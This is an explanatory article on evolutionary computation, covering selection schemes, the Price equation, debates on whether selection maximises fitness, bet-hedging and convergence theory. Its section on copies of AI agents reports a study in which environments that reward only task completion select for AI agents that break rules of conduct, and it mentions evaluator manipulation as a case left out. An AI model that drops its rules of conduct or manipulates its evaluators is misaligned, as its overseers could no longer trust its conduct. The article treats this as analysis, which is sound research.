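# Evolving intelligent agents: fitness functions, reproduction and selection pressure

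## How artificial evolution produces an agent

Evolutionary computation is a family of methods that produce designs, programs and agents by imitating Darwinian evolution on a computer. An agent is anything that takes in observations and responds with actions, such as a robot's controller or a program that plays a game. A program generates many candidates, tests each of them, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats the cycle, often for hundreds of generations, so nobody writes the agent's behaviour by hand. In *Evolutionary Computation*, Altenberg (2016) contrasts this with the usual practice of constructing a solution from first principles.

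Eiben and Smith's *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things* describes an antenna that engineers evolved for NASA's ST5 spacecraft, the first computer-evolved hardware in space. It also reviews experiments in which robots moved without coordination at first and efficiently after a few hundred generations. Such robots can look as though they are trying to score well. Whether anything inside them corresponds to that purpose depends on what selection acts on and what information reaches the agent.

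### The loop

A genetic algorithm, the best-known form of artificial evolution, keeps a population of distinct individuals and breeds each new generation from selected parents. Each individual has a genotype, the inherited description of an agent, which may be a string of bits, a list of neural-network weights, or the source code of a program. The genotype produces the phenotype, which is the agent's body (if it has one) and its behaviour.

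In 1987, the political scientist Robert Axelrod evolved strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. The core of each genotype was a list of moves, one for each of the 64 possible histories of the last three rounds, which makes about 2<sup>64</sup> possible strategies. The phenotype was the player that followed this list. *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer, 2020) reports that the algorithm arrived at tit for tat (cooperate unless the opponent has just defected) without any hint. The algorithm also found strategies that scored better than tit for tat by exploiting weaknesses in the sample opponents.

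The program then evaluates each agent by running it and applying a fitness function, a rule written by the experimenter that gives the agent a score. Scoring a bit string can be a matter of counting, but scoring a robot involves more steps. Eiben and Smith describe a four-part chain in which the genotype determines the phenotype, the phenotype produces behaviour, and the behaviour determines the fitness score. Behaviour also depends on the surroundings, so the same genotype can score well on one floor and badly on another.

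Vié and colleagues work through the remaining steps with three-bit strings. Suppose that each bit determines an agent's response to one of three situations and that 1 is always the right response. The random starting population is 010, 101 and 000, and the fitness function counts the ones, so the scores are 1, 2 and 0. Selection picks 010 and 101 as parents. Recombination cuts both strings after the first bit and swaps the tails, which gives the children 001 and 110. Mutation then flips the last bit of 110, which produces 111, the best possible string. Mutation doesn't depend on which change would help, so it could have flipped the first bit instead and produced 010, with a score of 1.

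Designers set how often each operation applies. With a crossover rate of 0.9, one pair of children in ten consists of plain copies of the parents. With a mutation rate of zero, the search runs short of new genetic material, while a very high rate breaks up good genotypes soon after they appear. Designers also decide which individuals the children replace. In the simplest scheme, the children replace all the parents. Many algorithms add elitism, which carries the best individuals over unchanged. Genitor, a system that Darrell Whitley described in 1989, produces one child at a time, picking a parent by rank and replacing the worst individual in the current population with the child.

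Eiben and Smith point out that only the fitness function and the translation of genotypes into phenotypes change from one application of an evolutionary algorithm to the next. Mutation and recombination depend on the type of data in the genotype. Selection uses only the fitness scores, so two agents with equal scores are equally likely to be selected, even if they reached those scores in different ways.

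### Two meanings of fitness

In a genetic algorithm, "fitness" usually means the score that the fitness function gives an individual. In biology it means reproductive fitness, the number of offspring that an individual leaves or is likely to leave. Wild animals receive no score, but advantages such as strength, attractiveness or fit with their surroundings affect how many young they have. The two meanings are easy to confuse because algorithm designers deliberately make the number of offspring depend on the score.

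The selection operator makes the tie. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, write it out for proportional selection, the scheme in which an agent's chance of becoming a parent is its share of the total score. If the population has a constant size and children replace all the parents, then

expected copies of agent *i* = *f<sub>i</sub>* / *f̄*,

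where *f<sub>i</sub>* is the agent's score and *f̄* is the population's mean score. An agent that scores twice the mean can expect two copies, and an agent at half the mean can expect half a copy. Take this rule away and the score is only a number in a log file.

Selection can also act on deaths. *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2009) uses a scheme in which small groups compete and the worst member of each group leaves the population, and notes that fitter individuals then have more offspring simply because they survive longer. Reproductive fitness can exist without any score, as it does among programs that copy themselves in computer memory.

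### Three ways to choose parents

Four agents score 10, 20, 30 and 40. The table shows each agent's chance of becoming the parent in a single draw under different rules.

| Score | Proportional | Proportional, after adding 100 to every score | Tournament of two | Truncation, top half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
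| 40 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Proportional selection works like a roulette wheel on which each agent has a slot as wide as its score. The scores total 100, so the agents' chances run from 0.1 to 0.4. If an experimenter gives every robot 100 extra points for staying upright, and all of them already do, the total becomes 500 and the chances narrow to between 0.22 and 0.28. The agents behave and rank as before, but the best agent's expected number of copies in the next generation of four falls from 1.6 to 1.12, and the worst agent's rises from 0.4 to 0.88. The University of Kassel's *Populationsmanagement* (2024), a set of lecture slides, lists this sensitivity among the scheme's drawbacks. Another drawback is that scores must be positive, since a slot cannot have negative width.

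Tournament selection draws a few agents at random and makes the best of them a parent. Four agents with scores of 40, 30, 20 and 10 form six possible pairs. The best agent wins three of these, the second wins two, the third wins one, and the last wins none. If the program may draw the same agent twice, the last agent keeps a small chance of winning. *Feedback Control of Turbulent Shear Flows by Genetic Programming* (2015) gives the general probability that an agent of rank *i* in a population of *n* wins a tournament of *n<sub>p</sub>* contestants as ((*n* − *i*)/(*n* − 1))<sup>*n<sub>p</sub>*−1</sup>. The formula uses an agent's rank rather than its score, so adding 100 to every score or widening the leader's margin changes nothing. If the top score rises from 40 to 400, proportional selection gives that agent 87 per cent of all draws, but it still wins half of all tournaments of two.

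Truncation selection sorts the population by fitness, keeps a fixed fraction *T* from the top and discards the rest. Each survivor then has the same chance of being chosen as a parent, 1/(*TN*) in a population of *N*. With *T* at one half, the agents with 30 and 40 points are equally likely to become parents. *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization* gives the classical evolution strategies, a German line of work from the 1960s and 1970s, as examples of this rule. Truncation also depends only on rank order, so an agent just below the cutoff leaves no offspring, however small the gap in score.

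All these rules favour higher scores, but they differ considerably in how many extra offspring a given lead in score produces, which the fitness function does not determine.

### Selection pressure and diversity

Selection pressure is how strongly differences in score or survival translate into differences in the number of offspring. In the example, adding 100 points almost eliminated the pressure under proportional selection. Pressure is easier to control in tournaments, where it rises with the number of contestants, as Miller and Goldberg show in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*. If three of the four agents enter each tournament, the agent with 40 points wins three tournaments in four and the agent with 30 wins the rest. If all four enter, the best agent is the only parent.

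Selection pressure is commonly measured by takeover time, which Günter Rudolph defines as the expected number of rounds of selection until a single copy of the best individual has multiplied to fill the population. For 100 agents with scores spread evenly between zero and a maximum, the formulas of Goldberg and Deb give about 460 generations under proportional selection, about 9 under tournaments of two, and fewer than 3 under tournaments of ten. Proportional selection is so much slower because it weakens as good agents spread. The mean score rises towards the best score, so the best agent's ratio *f<sub>i</sub>*/*f̄* falls towards 1 and it has hardly any advantage left. These calculations leave out mutation and recombination, so they measure how fast copies spread and give little indication of how soon a good agent will appear.

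Too much selection pressure causes premature convergence. The descendants of an early leader fill the population before better alternatives can develop, and recombination between near-identical parents produces almost nothing new. In the worst case, according to *Fitness Uniform Deletion*, the whole population gets stuck at a local optimum, a solution better than all its close variants but worse than something further away. For example, Goldberg and Deb calculate that in Genitor, at its strongest setting, the number of copies of the best individual initially grows about 7.4-fold per generation, compared with twofold for tournaments of two. They suspect that this rapid growth is why Whitley turned to large populations, or several separate ones.

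Fast convergence can also spread a gene that contributes little to the score through the whole population, because the gene happened to be in the same genotype as a very useful one. Goldberg and Deb describe such accidents even in easy problems with no randomness in the scoring. So if every member of an evolved population has a trait, that is weak evidence that the trait helped.

Weak pressure does not preserve diversity either. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, removed pressure by giving every individual the same score, and ran selection without mutation or recombination. With roulette-wheel selection, a population of 100 became identical after 205 generations on average, and a population of 400 after 818. The cause is genetic drift, in which chance differences in how often individuals are copied accumulate over generations.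 Roughly 37 per cent of individuals get no copy each generation, so their lineages end, and in a finite population one genotype eventually remains. Gulayeva and colleagues found no loss of diversity with a sampling method that spins the wheel once and selects individuals at equally spaced markers, because with equal scores each individual then gets exactly one copy.

Very strong selection pressure therefore removes diversity quickly, in favour of an early leader, while very weak pressure removes it slowly, in favour of a random survivor. Mutation restores some of it. To preserve more, Hutter and Legg propose a selection scheme that favours individuals with rare fitness scores, even low ones. The right amount of pressure depends on the problem, and Vié and colleagues offer no general value.

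### Reinforcement learning, and what an agent observes

Reinforcement learning also produces agents from numerical feedback. It trains a policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, which takes an observation and returns an action or a probability for each available action. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network. As the agent acts, the environment returns rewards, numbers that may be zero for most of a run, and training aims for a policy that collects a high total over time. Evolution is one way to search for such a policy. The textbook chapter *Evolutionary Algorithms* describes starting with a diverse set of policies, running each as an agent in the environment, and repeatedly improving the set. Total reward serves as the fitness score.

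Policy gradient methods instead typically train one policy and let it vary its actions. Suppose a policy turns left or right with equal probability at some junction, and on one occasion it turns left and does better than usual. The probability of turning left is a differentiable function of the network's weights, so calculus gives the direction in which to adjust each weight to make a left turn more likely at that junction. In symbols, the weights *θ* move along the average of *A* ∇<sub>*θ*</sub> log *π<sub>θ</sub>*(*a*|*s*), where *s* is the situation, *a* the action taken, *π<sub>θ</sub>* the policy, and *A* a measure of how much better than usual the result was. A genetic algorithm needs only the final score and a genotype to copy, and doesn't use this record of situations and actions.

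An evolved agent does not need to observe its fitness, although an experimenter could give it the score as an extra input. The surrounding program calculates the score, usually after the run is over, and uses it to set how many copies of the genotype it makes. For example, a wheeled robot may evolve under a fitness function for avoiding walls, with a controller that has only distance sensors as inputs and wheel speeds as outputs. The controller receives neither its score nor any record of how its ancestors did, and in the basic set-up its weights stay fixed throughout its life. It turns away from walls because controllers that failed to do so left fewer copies.

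Much the same is true of reinforcement learning. The reward goes to the update rule, and the policy network may have no input for it, which the common comparison to rewarding a pet tends to hide. However, a policy gradient adjusts the policy that earned the reward, while a genetic algorithm leaves the tested agent unchanged and alters the make-up of the next generation.

### Origins

Alan Turing described both an evolution-like search for machine designs and learning from reward and punishment in one section of the 1950 paper that proposed his imitation game, a test of whether a machine can pass for a human in written conversation. Turing (1950) estimated that programming an adult mind directly might take sixty people fifty years. He suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it instead. The first attempt was unlikely to be good, so the experimenter should try one child machine,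 see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution, in which the machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutation, and natural selection corresponds to "judgment of the experimenter". He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to cure it. He also described a machine in which a reward signal makes the preceding events more likely to recur and a punishment signal makes them less likely. He wrote that he had taught one such machine a few things, but that his teaching methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

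Several groups then built working systems. Lawrence Fogel, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh published *Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution* in 1966. They evolved finite-state machines, which switch between a limited number of internal states as symbols arrive and emit a symbol each time, and scored them on how well they predicted the next symbol. In Germany, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed evolution strategies for engineering problems, with books in 1973 and 1977. In recent machine learning, "evolution strategies" mostly refers to a method that creates many variants of one set of parameters by adding random noise, scores each variant and moves the parameters towards the better ones.

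John Holland's *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975) established the genetic algorithm. Holland wanted to study how adaptation works in nature, but most people who took up his algorithm wanted to use it for optimisation. The separate schools of artificial evolution merged during the 1990s under the name evolutionary computation.

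## Theory: when evolved agents act as if maximising fitness

An observer can predict most of the evolved wall-avoiding robot's movements by assuming that it is trying to score well, even though its controller never receives the score. This makes the robot an as-if maximiser, an agent whose behaviour an observer can predict by assuming that it maximises some quantity, regardless of how it works internally.

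Biologists who study animal behaviour routinely assume that animals act as if they maximise their reproductive fitness. To explain how long a bird searches one patch of ground before moving on, they calculate which search time would leave the most offspring and compare it with what the bird does. Birch reports in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* that population geneticists, who calculate how gene frequencies change, mostly doubt that any general result justifies this assumption. The arguments on both sides concern inheritance and numbers of offspring, so many of them apply to copied programs as well as to animals.

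### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average of any inherited quantity changes from one generation to the next. Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, derives it from the definitions of its terms:

Δ*p̄* = Cov(*w<sub>i</sub>*, *p<sub>i</sub>*) / *w̄* + E(*w<sub>i</sub>* Δ*p<sub>i</sub>*) / *w̄*

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the value of the quantity in individual *i*, for example 1 if it carries a certain gene and 0 if not. The individual's number of offspring is *w<sub>i</sub>*, and *w̄* is the mean number. Δ*p<sub>i</sub>* is the average value among *i*'s offspring minus *i*'s own value, and E stands for the average over all parents. On the left, Δ*p̄* is the change in the population's average.

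The first term, a covariance, is the effect of selection. It is positive if individuals with more of the quantity tend to leave more offspring. The second term covers changes during transmission, such as mutation.

Suppose that two robots out of four carry a gene for turning early.

| Robot | Gene (*p<sub>i</sub>*) | Offspring (*w<sub>i</sub>*) | *w<sub>i</sub>* × *p<sub>i</sub>* |
|---|---|---|---|
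| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

The covariance is the mean of the products minus the product of the means, 0.75 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. With perfect copying, the gene's frequency therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.75, matching the three of four offspring that carry it. If a mutation deletes the gene in one of robot 1's two offspring, Δ*p*<sub>1</sub> is −0.5 and the second term is 2 × (−0.5) / 4 = −0.25. This cancels the effect of selection, so the frequency stays at 0.5.

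The equation holds for any population because it only rearranges definitions, and Grafen compares the bare version to an accounting identity. It doesn't distinguish a robot that left two offspring through skill from one that left two through luck in the draw. It also gives only the average in the next generation, not the full set of genotypes, so it isn't enough on its own to calculate the generation after that.

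### Fisher's theorem

The equation applies to any inherited quantity, including a score. In the earlier example, four agents have scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40 under proportional selection. If the copies inherit their parents' scores exactly, the expected rise in the mean score is the variance of the scores divided by their mean. This is 125 / 25 = 5, so the expected mean rises from 25 to 30. Because a variance is never negative, selection never lowers the expected mean under these assumptions.

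Ronald Fisher published a general result of this form in 1930 and called it the fundamental theorem of natural selection. It replaces the full variance with the additive genetic variance in fitness, the part that comes from adding up the average effects of separate genes. Early commentators, notably Sewall Wright, took the theorem to support a picture in which populations climb to the peaks of an "adaptive landscape" whose height is mean fitness, but Fisher rejected this reading.

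Lehmann and Rousset (2014) explain in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization* why mean fitness can fail to rise. In a population of constant size, the mean number of offspring is always one, however much individuals differ. The calculation with the four scores assumed that offspring inherit their parents' success, but often they don't. A robot that left two offspring because it was faster than its rivals passes on its speed, but its offspring compete against faster rivals, so they may not match its success.

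In 1972 Price proposed an interpretation under which the theorem is exactly true. It then covers only the part of the change in mean fitness that would have occurred if every gene's average effect on fitness had stayed the same. These effects often depend on which other genes are common, and selection changes which genes are common. Birch therefore denies that this partial change is selection's whole contribution. One can add the condition that the genetic environment stays constant, but selection itself changes that environment wherever genes interact.

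### Four claims about maximisation

"Selection maximises fitness" can mean several things, and Birch separates four of them. He labels them MAX-A to MAX-D.

| | At equilibrium | During change |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness of the population | MAX-A: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum | MAX-B: selection reliably moves the population towards higher mean fitness |
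| Fitness of each individual | MAX-C: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every individual has the phenotype that maximises its own fitness among the feasible options | MAX-D: selection reliably moves the population towards such a state |

Wright's landscape belongs in the first row and as-if maximisers in the second, where the model is the rational chooser of economics. The claims about equilibrium are also independent of the claims about change, because selection might push a population uphill without it ever stopping at a peak.

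MAX-A and MAX-B hold in some simple models. These models have one locus (a position on the genome where alternative versions of a gene can sit), random mating, fitness differences due only to survival, and fitness values that don't depend on how common each type is. Each of the following cases drops one of these conditions or considers the individual instead of the population.

### Recombination and paired genes

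In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran constructed a model with two loci in which mean fitness falls over time and the population settles far from any peak. Recombination causes this problem in such models, as a genetic algorithm with two-bit genotypes can illustrate. Suppose that 00 and 11 each score 10, while 01 and 10 score nothing. In a large population that is half 00 and half 11, every agent has the top score. If parents pair at random and crossover swaps their second bits, half of the pairs are mixed, and all the children of mixed pairs are 01 or 10. The mean score therefore drops from 10 to 5 in one generation. This can happen because a gene is copied according to how well its current carriers do, but its effect in the next generation depends on the genes it is combined with there.

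Individuals can also fall short of maximum fitness at a stable equilibrium with a single locus. Humans carry two copies of most genes. One copy of the sickle-cell gene gives some protection against malaria, and two copies cause sickle-cell anaemia. Suppose, for illustration, that people with one copy have a relative fitness of 1, people with none 0.8, and people with two 0.2. The gene frequencies then stop changing when the sickle-cell gene makes up a fifth of all copies, with only 32 per cent of people having the fittest combination, 64 per cent lacking the protection, and 4 per cent having the disease. Parents with the fittest combination cannot pass it on reliably, because each child receives only one of a parent's two copies.

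Mean fitness in this example is 0.84, the highest that any frequency of the gene can give under random mating. So MAX-A holds but MAX-C doesn't. This obstacle doesn't arise when an algorithm copies whole genotypes, because copies of the best agent are as fit as the original unless they mutate.

### Frequency dependence and the prisoner's dilemma

With frequency dependence, an individual's fitness depends on how common each type is. The prisoner's dilemma is a standard example. Suppose agents meet in random pairs, play once, and have as many offspring as their payoff. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0.

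If *x* is the fraction of cooperators, a cooperator can expect 3*x* offspring and a defector 5*x* + (1 − *x*) = 1 + 4*x*. A defector can always expect 1 + *x* more offspring than a cooperator, so the defectors' share grows. Mean fitness is 1 + 3*x* − *x*², which falls from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when nobody does. Starting from 90 per cent cooperators, the decline takes eight generations.

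| Generation | Cooperators | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.89 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.69 |
| 4 | 48% | 2.21 |
| 6 | 16% | 1.45 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 1.02 |

Selection alone takes the population from nearly tripling every generation to barely replacing itself. MAX-A and MAX-B both fail. Yet each defector is playing its best response, because an agent that switched to cooperation among defectors would have no offspring instead of one. This is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which everyone plays a best response. The agents are as-if maximisers, given the behaviour of the others. Okasha and Paternotte (2014) point out in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links* that individual maximisation and maximisation of the mean are therefore separate subjects.

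Relatedness changes which behaviour selection favours, but selection still doesn't always maximise average fecundity. In one of Lehmann and Rousset's models, helping reduces the helper's fecundity by *C* and raises a neighbour's by *B*, and *R* measures how much more likely than average the neighbour is to carry the same gene. Helping spreads if *RB* > *C*, but it raises average fecundity whenever *B* > *C*. With *B* = 3, *C* = 1 and *R* = 0.25, each act of help is a net gain of 2 for the population, but selection eliminates helping because *RB* is only 0.75.

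Frequency dependence can also keep a population from stabilising. When strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, each one spreads until the strategy that beats it takes over. Each replacement favours the type that is fitter at the time, but improvements don't accumulate, so these cases count against MAX-D.

### What Grafen's links prove

The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to give the as-if assumption a mathematical basis in a project he calls formal Darwinism. In his view, falling mean fitness is irrelevant, because field biologists are thinking of an individual's phenotype when they speak of optimisation, and mean fitness is a property of a whole population. *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program* (Grafen, 2002) therefore connects changes in gene frequency to the choices of an imaginary individual decision-maker.

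This decision-maker faces an optimisation programme, which consists of a set *X* of available phenotypes and a quantity to maximise. The quantity is the expected number of offspring relative to the population's mean. Grafen then defines two conditions on a population. There is "scope for selection" if the average of some possible inherited quantity can be expected to change, which is the case whenever individuals differ in expected relative fitness. There is "potential for positive selection" if some phenotype in *X* would spread were it present. He proves four links:

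1. If every individual acts optimally, there is neither scope nor potential for selection.
2. If all individuals do equally well but less than optimally, there is no scope for selection, but there is potential.
3. If individuals differ in expected fitness, there is scope for selection, and the expected change in every gene's frequency equals its covariance with relative fitness.
4. If there is neither scope nor potential for selection, every individual acts optimally.

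The links hold for any number of loci and any interactions between genes. They also hold under uncertainty, where the optimal individual behaves like a statistician who makes the best use of the available information. But the proofs assume perfect transmission, with no mutation and no gene that gets into more than its fair share of eggs or sperm. They also assume that all individuals face the same problem, so that swapping the phenotypes of any two would swap their expected fitness. The 2002 version further assumes that an individual's fitness does not depend on what others do, which rules out the prisoner's dilemma.

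Grafen later extended the theory to social behaviour by changing the maximised quantity to inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's effects on its relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. This extension requires that the effects of different individuals add up. When they don't, Lehmann and Rousset can still construct a function that the stable behaviour maximises, but this function no longer corresponds to fecundity or fitness, and they doubt that thinking of individuals as maximising it gives much insight.

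The main objection to the links is that they establish neither MAX-C nor MAX-D. Birch describes a population in which everyone has the genotype AB, which alone produces the best phenotype. Every individual is optimal, so there is neither scope nor potential for selection. But after one round of random mating, a quarter of the population is AA, a quarter is BB, and only half is still optimal. At the sickle-cell equilibrium, there is both scope and potential for selection, yet the population doesn't change. The absence of scope and potential is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable equilibrium, so the links don't establish MAX-C. They don't establish MAX-D either, because they also hold in populations that change in cycles.

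Grafen raised cases like these himself and described his results as "in some ways weak". Okasha and Paternotte go further and conclude that the links cannot justify assuming that organisms are near the optimum, because the links would be true even in a world where genetic constraints kept most organisms far from it. The links do give a precise definition of an as-if maximiser of fitness.

### The streetcar theory and Okasha's moderate position

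Peter Hammerstein (1996) defends MAX-C with his "streetcar theory", which relies on mutation. An evolving population resembles a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. The temporary stops depend on genetic details, as the sickle-cell equilibrium does. But if a mutation gave the same protection against malaria without causing sickle-cell disease, it would spread, and the population would move on. Only a state that no feasible mutant can invade is a final stop, and Hammerstein argues that it will be a Nash equilibrium, with every individual playing a best response. Grafen cannot use this argument because his proofs assume no mutation.

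How far the streetcar gets is an empirical matter. Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, who obtained related results, note that selection on the trait must stay the same throughout the slow passage from one genetic equilibrium to the next. They would expect a short-term equilibrium instead in a newly colonised habitat. Suitable mutations must also be possible. An unchanging fitness function meets the first requirement, but whether the second is met depends on how the designer has encoded the agents. Meeting both still doesn't determine how long the search will take to reach an optimum.

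According to Wilson's review, the philosopher Samir Okasha takes a moderate position in his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. He accepts talk of goals for some products of evolution but is more wary of treating natural selection itself as an agent, which often leads to confusion. A cactus has no psychology, but one can treat it as an agent that aims to survive and its spines as part of its strategy. To be treated this way, the cactus must have what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contributed to one overall goal, the organism's fitness. Some flowering plants partly fail this test because their mitochondrial genes make them male-sterile, which helps those genes spread but doesn't serve the plant.

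Okasha concludes that no theorem shows that selection maximises fitness in general, so biologists have to justify the assumption with evidence about particular traits. Wilson objects that unity of purpose comes in degrees, as it does in people with conflicting aims, and is therefore a poor test of what counts as an agent. In a genetic algorithm without recombination, all the genes in a genotype leave copies together or not at all, so the plant's kind of conflict cannot arise.

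Birch also recommends looking for the conditions under which maximisation happens. He points out that if maximisation requires special conditions, as the sceptical argument holds, then a trait that comes close to maximising fitness is evidence that those conditions held while it evolved. Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, tests one attempt of this kind, in which Okasha and Johannes Martens start from simple games and look for a quantity that the players act as if they maximise. He finds that their answer does not apply to all kinds of interaction, and doubts that any single function would.

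### Shared risk and bet-hedging

Even when an agent's fitness does not depend on how others behave, selection may not favour the agents with the highest expected number of offspring. Suppose that in each generation, every member of a lineage faces the same state of the world, which is A with probability 0.7 and B otherwise. Each member must choose A or B before knowing the state. Members that choose correctly leave 3 offspring, and those that choose wrongly leave none.

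Always choosing A gives the highest expected number, 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. After ten generations, the founder of a lineage that always chooses A has about 1,670 expected descendants. But this average combines a 2.8 per cent chance of 59,049 descendants with a 97.2 per cent chance of none, since the first B wipes out the lineage.

If a share *f* of a lineage's members choose A, the lineage grows by a factor of 3*f* in state A and 3(1 − *f*) in state B. These factors multiply over generations, so the long-run growth rate depends on their average logarithm, 0.7 log(3*f*) + 0.3 log(3(1 − *f*)). This rate is highest when 0.7/*f* = 0.3/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 0.7.

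| Share choosing A | Expected offspring per member | Long-run growth factor per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.70 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| 0.90 | 1.98 | 1.40 |
| 0.99 | 2.09 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 2.10 | 0 (extinction) |

*The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) gives an example of this kind with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent. Choosing each option as often as it succeeds is called probability matching, and experimenters have observed it in people, pigeons, fish and ants. In Brennan and Lo's model it takes over the population, even though it looks irrational in an individual, and the individuals need no intelligence or even a nervous system. Biologists had earlier studied similar strategies as bet-hedging, and the same mathematics appears in finance as the Kelly criterion for making wealth grow fastest.

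The result in this example depends on the shared state and the severity of the penalty. If each member faced its own independent draw, a large lineage that always chose A would grow by a factor of about 2.1 every generation and outgrow all the others. By Brennan and Lo's general formula, if a wrong choice left one offspring instead of none, the best share choosing A would be 0.9, and if it left two, the best policy would be to always choose A.

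Bet-hedging need not rule out as-if maximisation if one changes the quantity being maximised. In *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, Grafen measures success by an individual's number of offspring relative to the population's average in the same generation. In a population where 70 per cent choose A, the average is 2.1 offspring in state A and 0.9 in state B. The expected relative number of offspring is then 0.7 × 3/2.1 = 1 for a member that chooses A and 0.3 × 3/0.9 = 1 for one that chooses B, so neither would gain by switching. The members therefore act as if maximising their expected relative number of offspring, which depends on what the rest of the population does.

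### Copies of AI agents

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, November 2026) applies the same model to a lineage of copies of an AI agent, such as the deployed instances of one AI model. Each copy chooses between completing its task and following a rule of conduct, for example between sending a document and withholding it. In the main example, the environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations and good conduct in the rest. In each generation the rewarded action is the same for all copies, and only copies that took it reproduce.

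The fastest-growing lineage completes the task 80 per cent of the time. Its copies are rewarded in only 68 per cent of cases, compared with 80 per cent for a copy that always completes the task, but a lineage of only such copies lasts five generations on average. If a lineage divides its choices in any other way, its growth rate falls below the maximum by the KL divergence (a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another) between the environment's rewards and the lineage's choices. If humans never reward the task in some situation, the best lineage never performs it there.

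Selection acts only on behaviour, so a test environment that rewards only task completion favours agents that act as if completing the task were their only goal, whatever objectives their designers gave them. Brennan and colleagues compare this selection with learning in a single agent, which keeps count of which actions were rewarded in each situation and adjusts its choices to match. They call this learning socialisation when humans supply the rewards. Selection can produce the same average behaviour in a population whose lineages never learn. If the lineages start with a suitable spread of fixed choices, changes in their sizes shift the population's average behaviour exactly as the counts shift the learner's.

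In a simulation, the counting agent experienced each situation about 139 times in a human environment, then moved to a task-only environment. After 21 exposures per situation there, its probability of breaking rules that humans had always enforced was 0.13. A small neural network that kept training on its full history did about as well, at 0.12. Networks trained only on the newest observation had a probability above 0.97 after 3.5 exposures.

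The matching result depends on how often the copies share a common state. If they do so in only half of the generations, the best share for the task rises from 0.80 to 0.88, and if they do so in one generation in ten, it rises to 0.97. Where each user judges their own copy independently, always completing the task is best. Brennan and colleagues also leave out agents that manipulate their evaluators, and they have no evidence that this kind of selection produced the behaviour of any deployed system. In practice, a developer with saved weights can restart a lineage after every running copy has been shut down, so extinction is far less serious than it is in the model.

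## Theory: what evolutionary search is guaranteed to find

Selection can only spread a good agent after mutation or recombination has produced one, and later mutations can destroy it. So even when selection favours high scores, we still have to ask whether an evolutionary algorithm ever settles on the highest-scoring genotype, and how long that takes. Most mathematical results on these questions are for bit strings with exact scores.

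### Convergence in the limit

The standard genetic algorithm, with crossover, mutation and proportional selection, never settles on the global optimum, the genotype with the highest score. Rudolph proved this in *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* by treating the whole population as the state of a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Mutation can flip any combination of bits, so any population has some chance of turning into any other in a single generation. Every possible population therefore keeps recurring, including those that lack the best genotype. As a result, the algorithm finds and loses the optimum infinitely often. This holds for any starting population and any type of crossover.

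Evolutionary search can easily lose the optimum through mutation. If a genotype has 100 bits and each flips with probability 1 in 100, a copy has only a 37 per cent chance of being unchanged.

This can be fixed by storing a copy of the best individual found so far, which mutation and selection can't change or remove. The search is certain to find the optimum eventually, and the algorithm then keeps it, so the probability that the algorithm holds the optimum tends to 1. Rudolph attributes this convergence to storing the best individual. A program that guessed strings at random and saved the best one would have the same guarantee.

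Rudolph also points out that the limit has no practical interest, because a program can enumerate a finite search space in finite time. For strings of 100 bits, this would take about 40 trillion years at a billion strings per second. A theorem about the limit can hold even if the search takes this long, whereas a real run ends after thousands or millions of evaluations.

The known guarantees are weaker for real numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. In *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy to a Critical Point*, Glasmachers studies a search with one parent and one mutated child, and its convergence to a critical point, which may be only a local peak. Many such methods adjust the size of their mutations during the search, which speeds it up. In *Self-Adaptation and Global Convergence*, Rudolph gives a counter-example in which a search that does this has a probability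 below 1 of reaching the global optimum, even though the fitness function is continuous. The proof for bit strings requires mutation to keep a minimum chance of producing any genotype, and shrinking mutations can remove that minimum.

### Running times

Running-time analysis is the study of how many evaluations an algorithm needs on average. It is most often applied to the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which has one parent and one child. In each step, the algorithm copies the parent's string of *n* bits, flips each bit in the copy with probability 1/*n*, and keeps the child if it scores at least as well as the parent.

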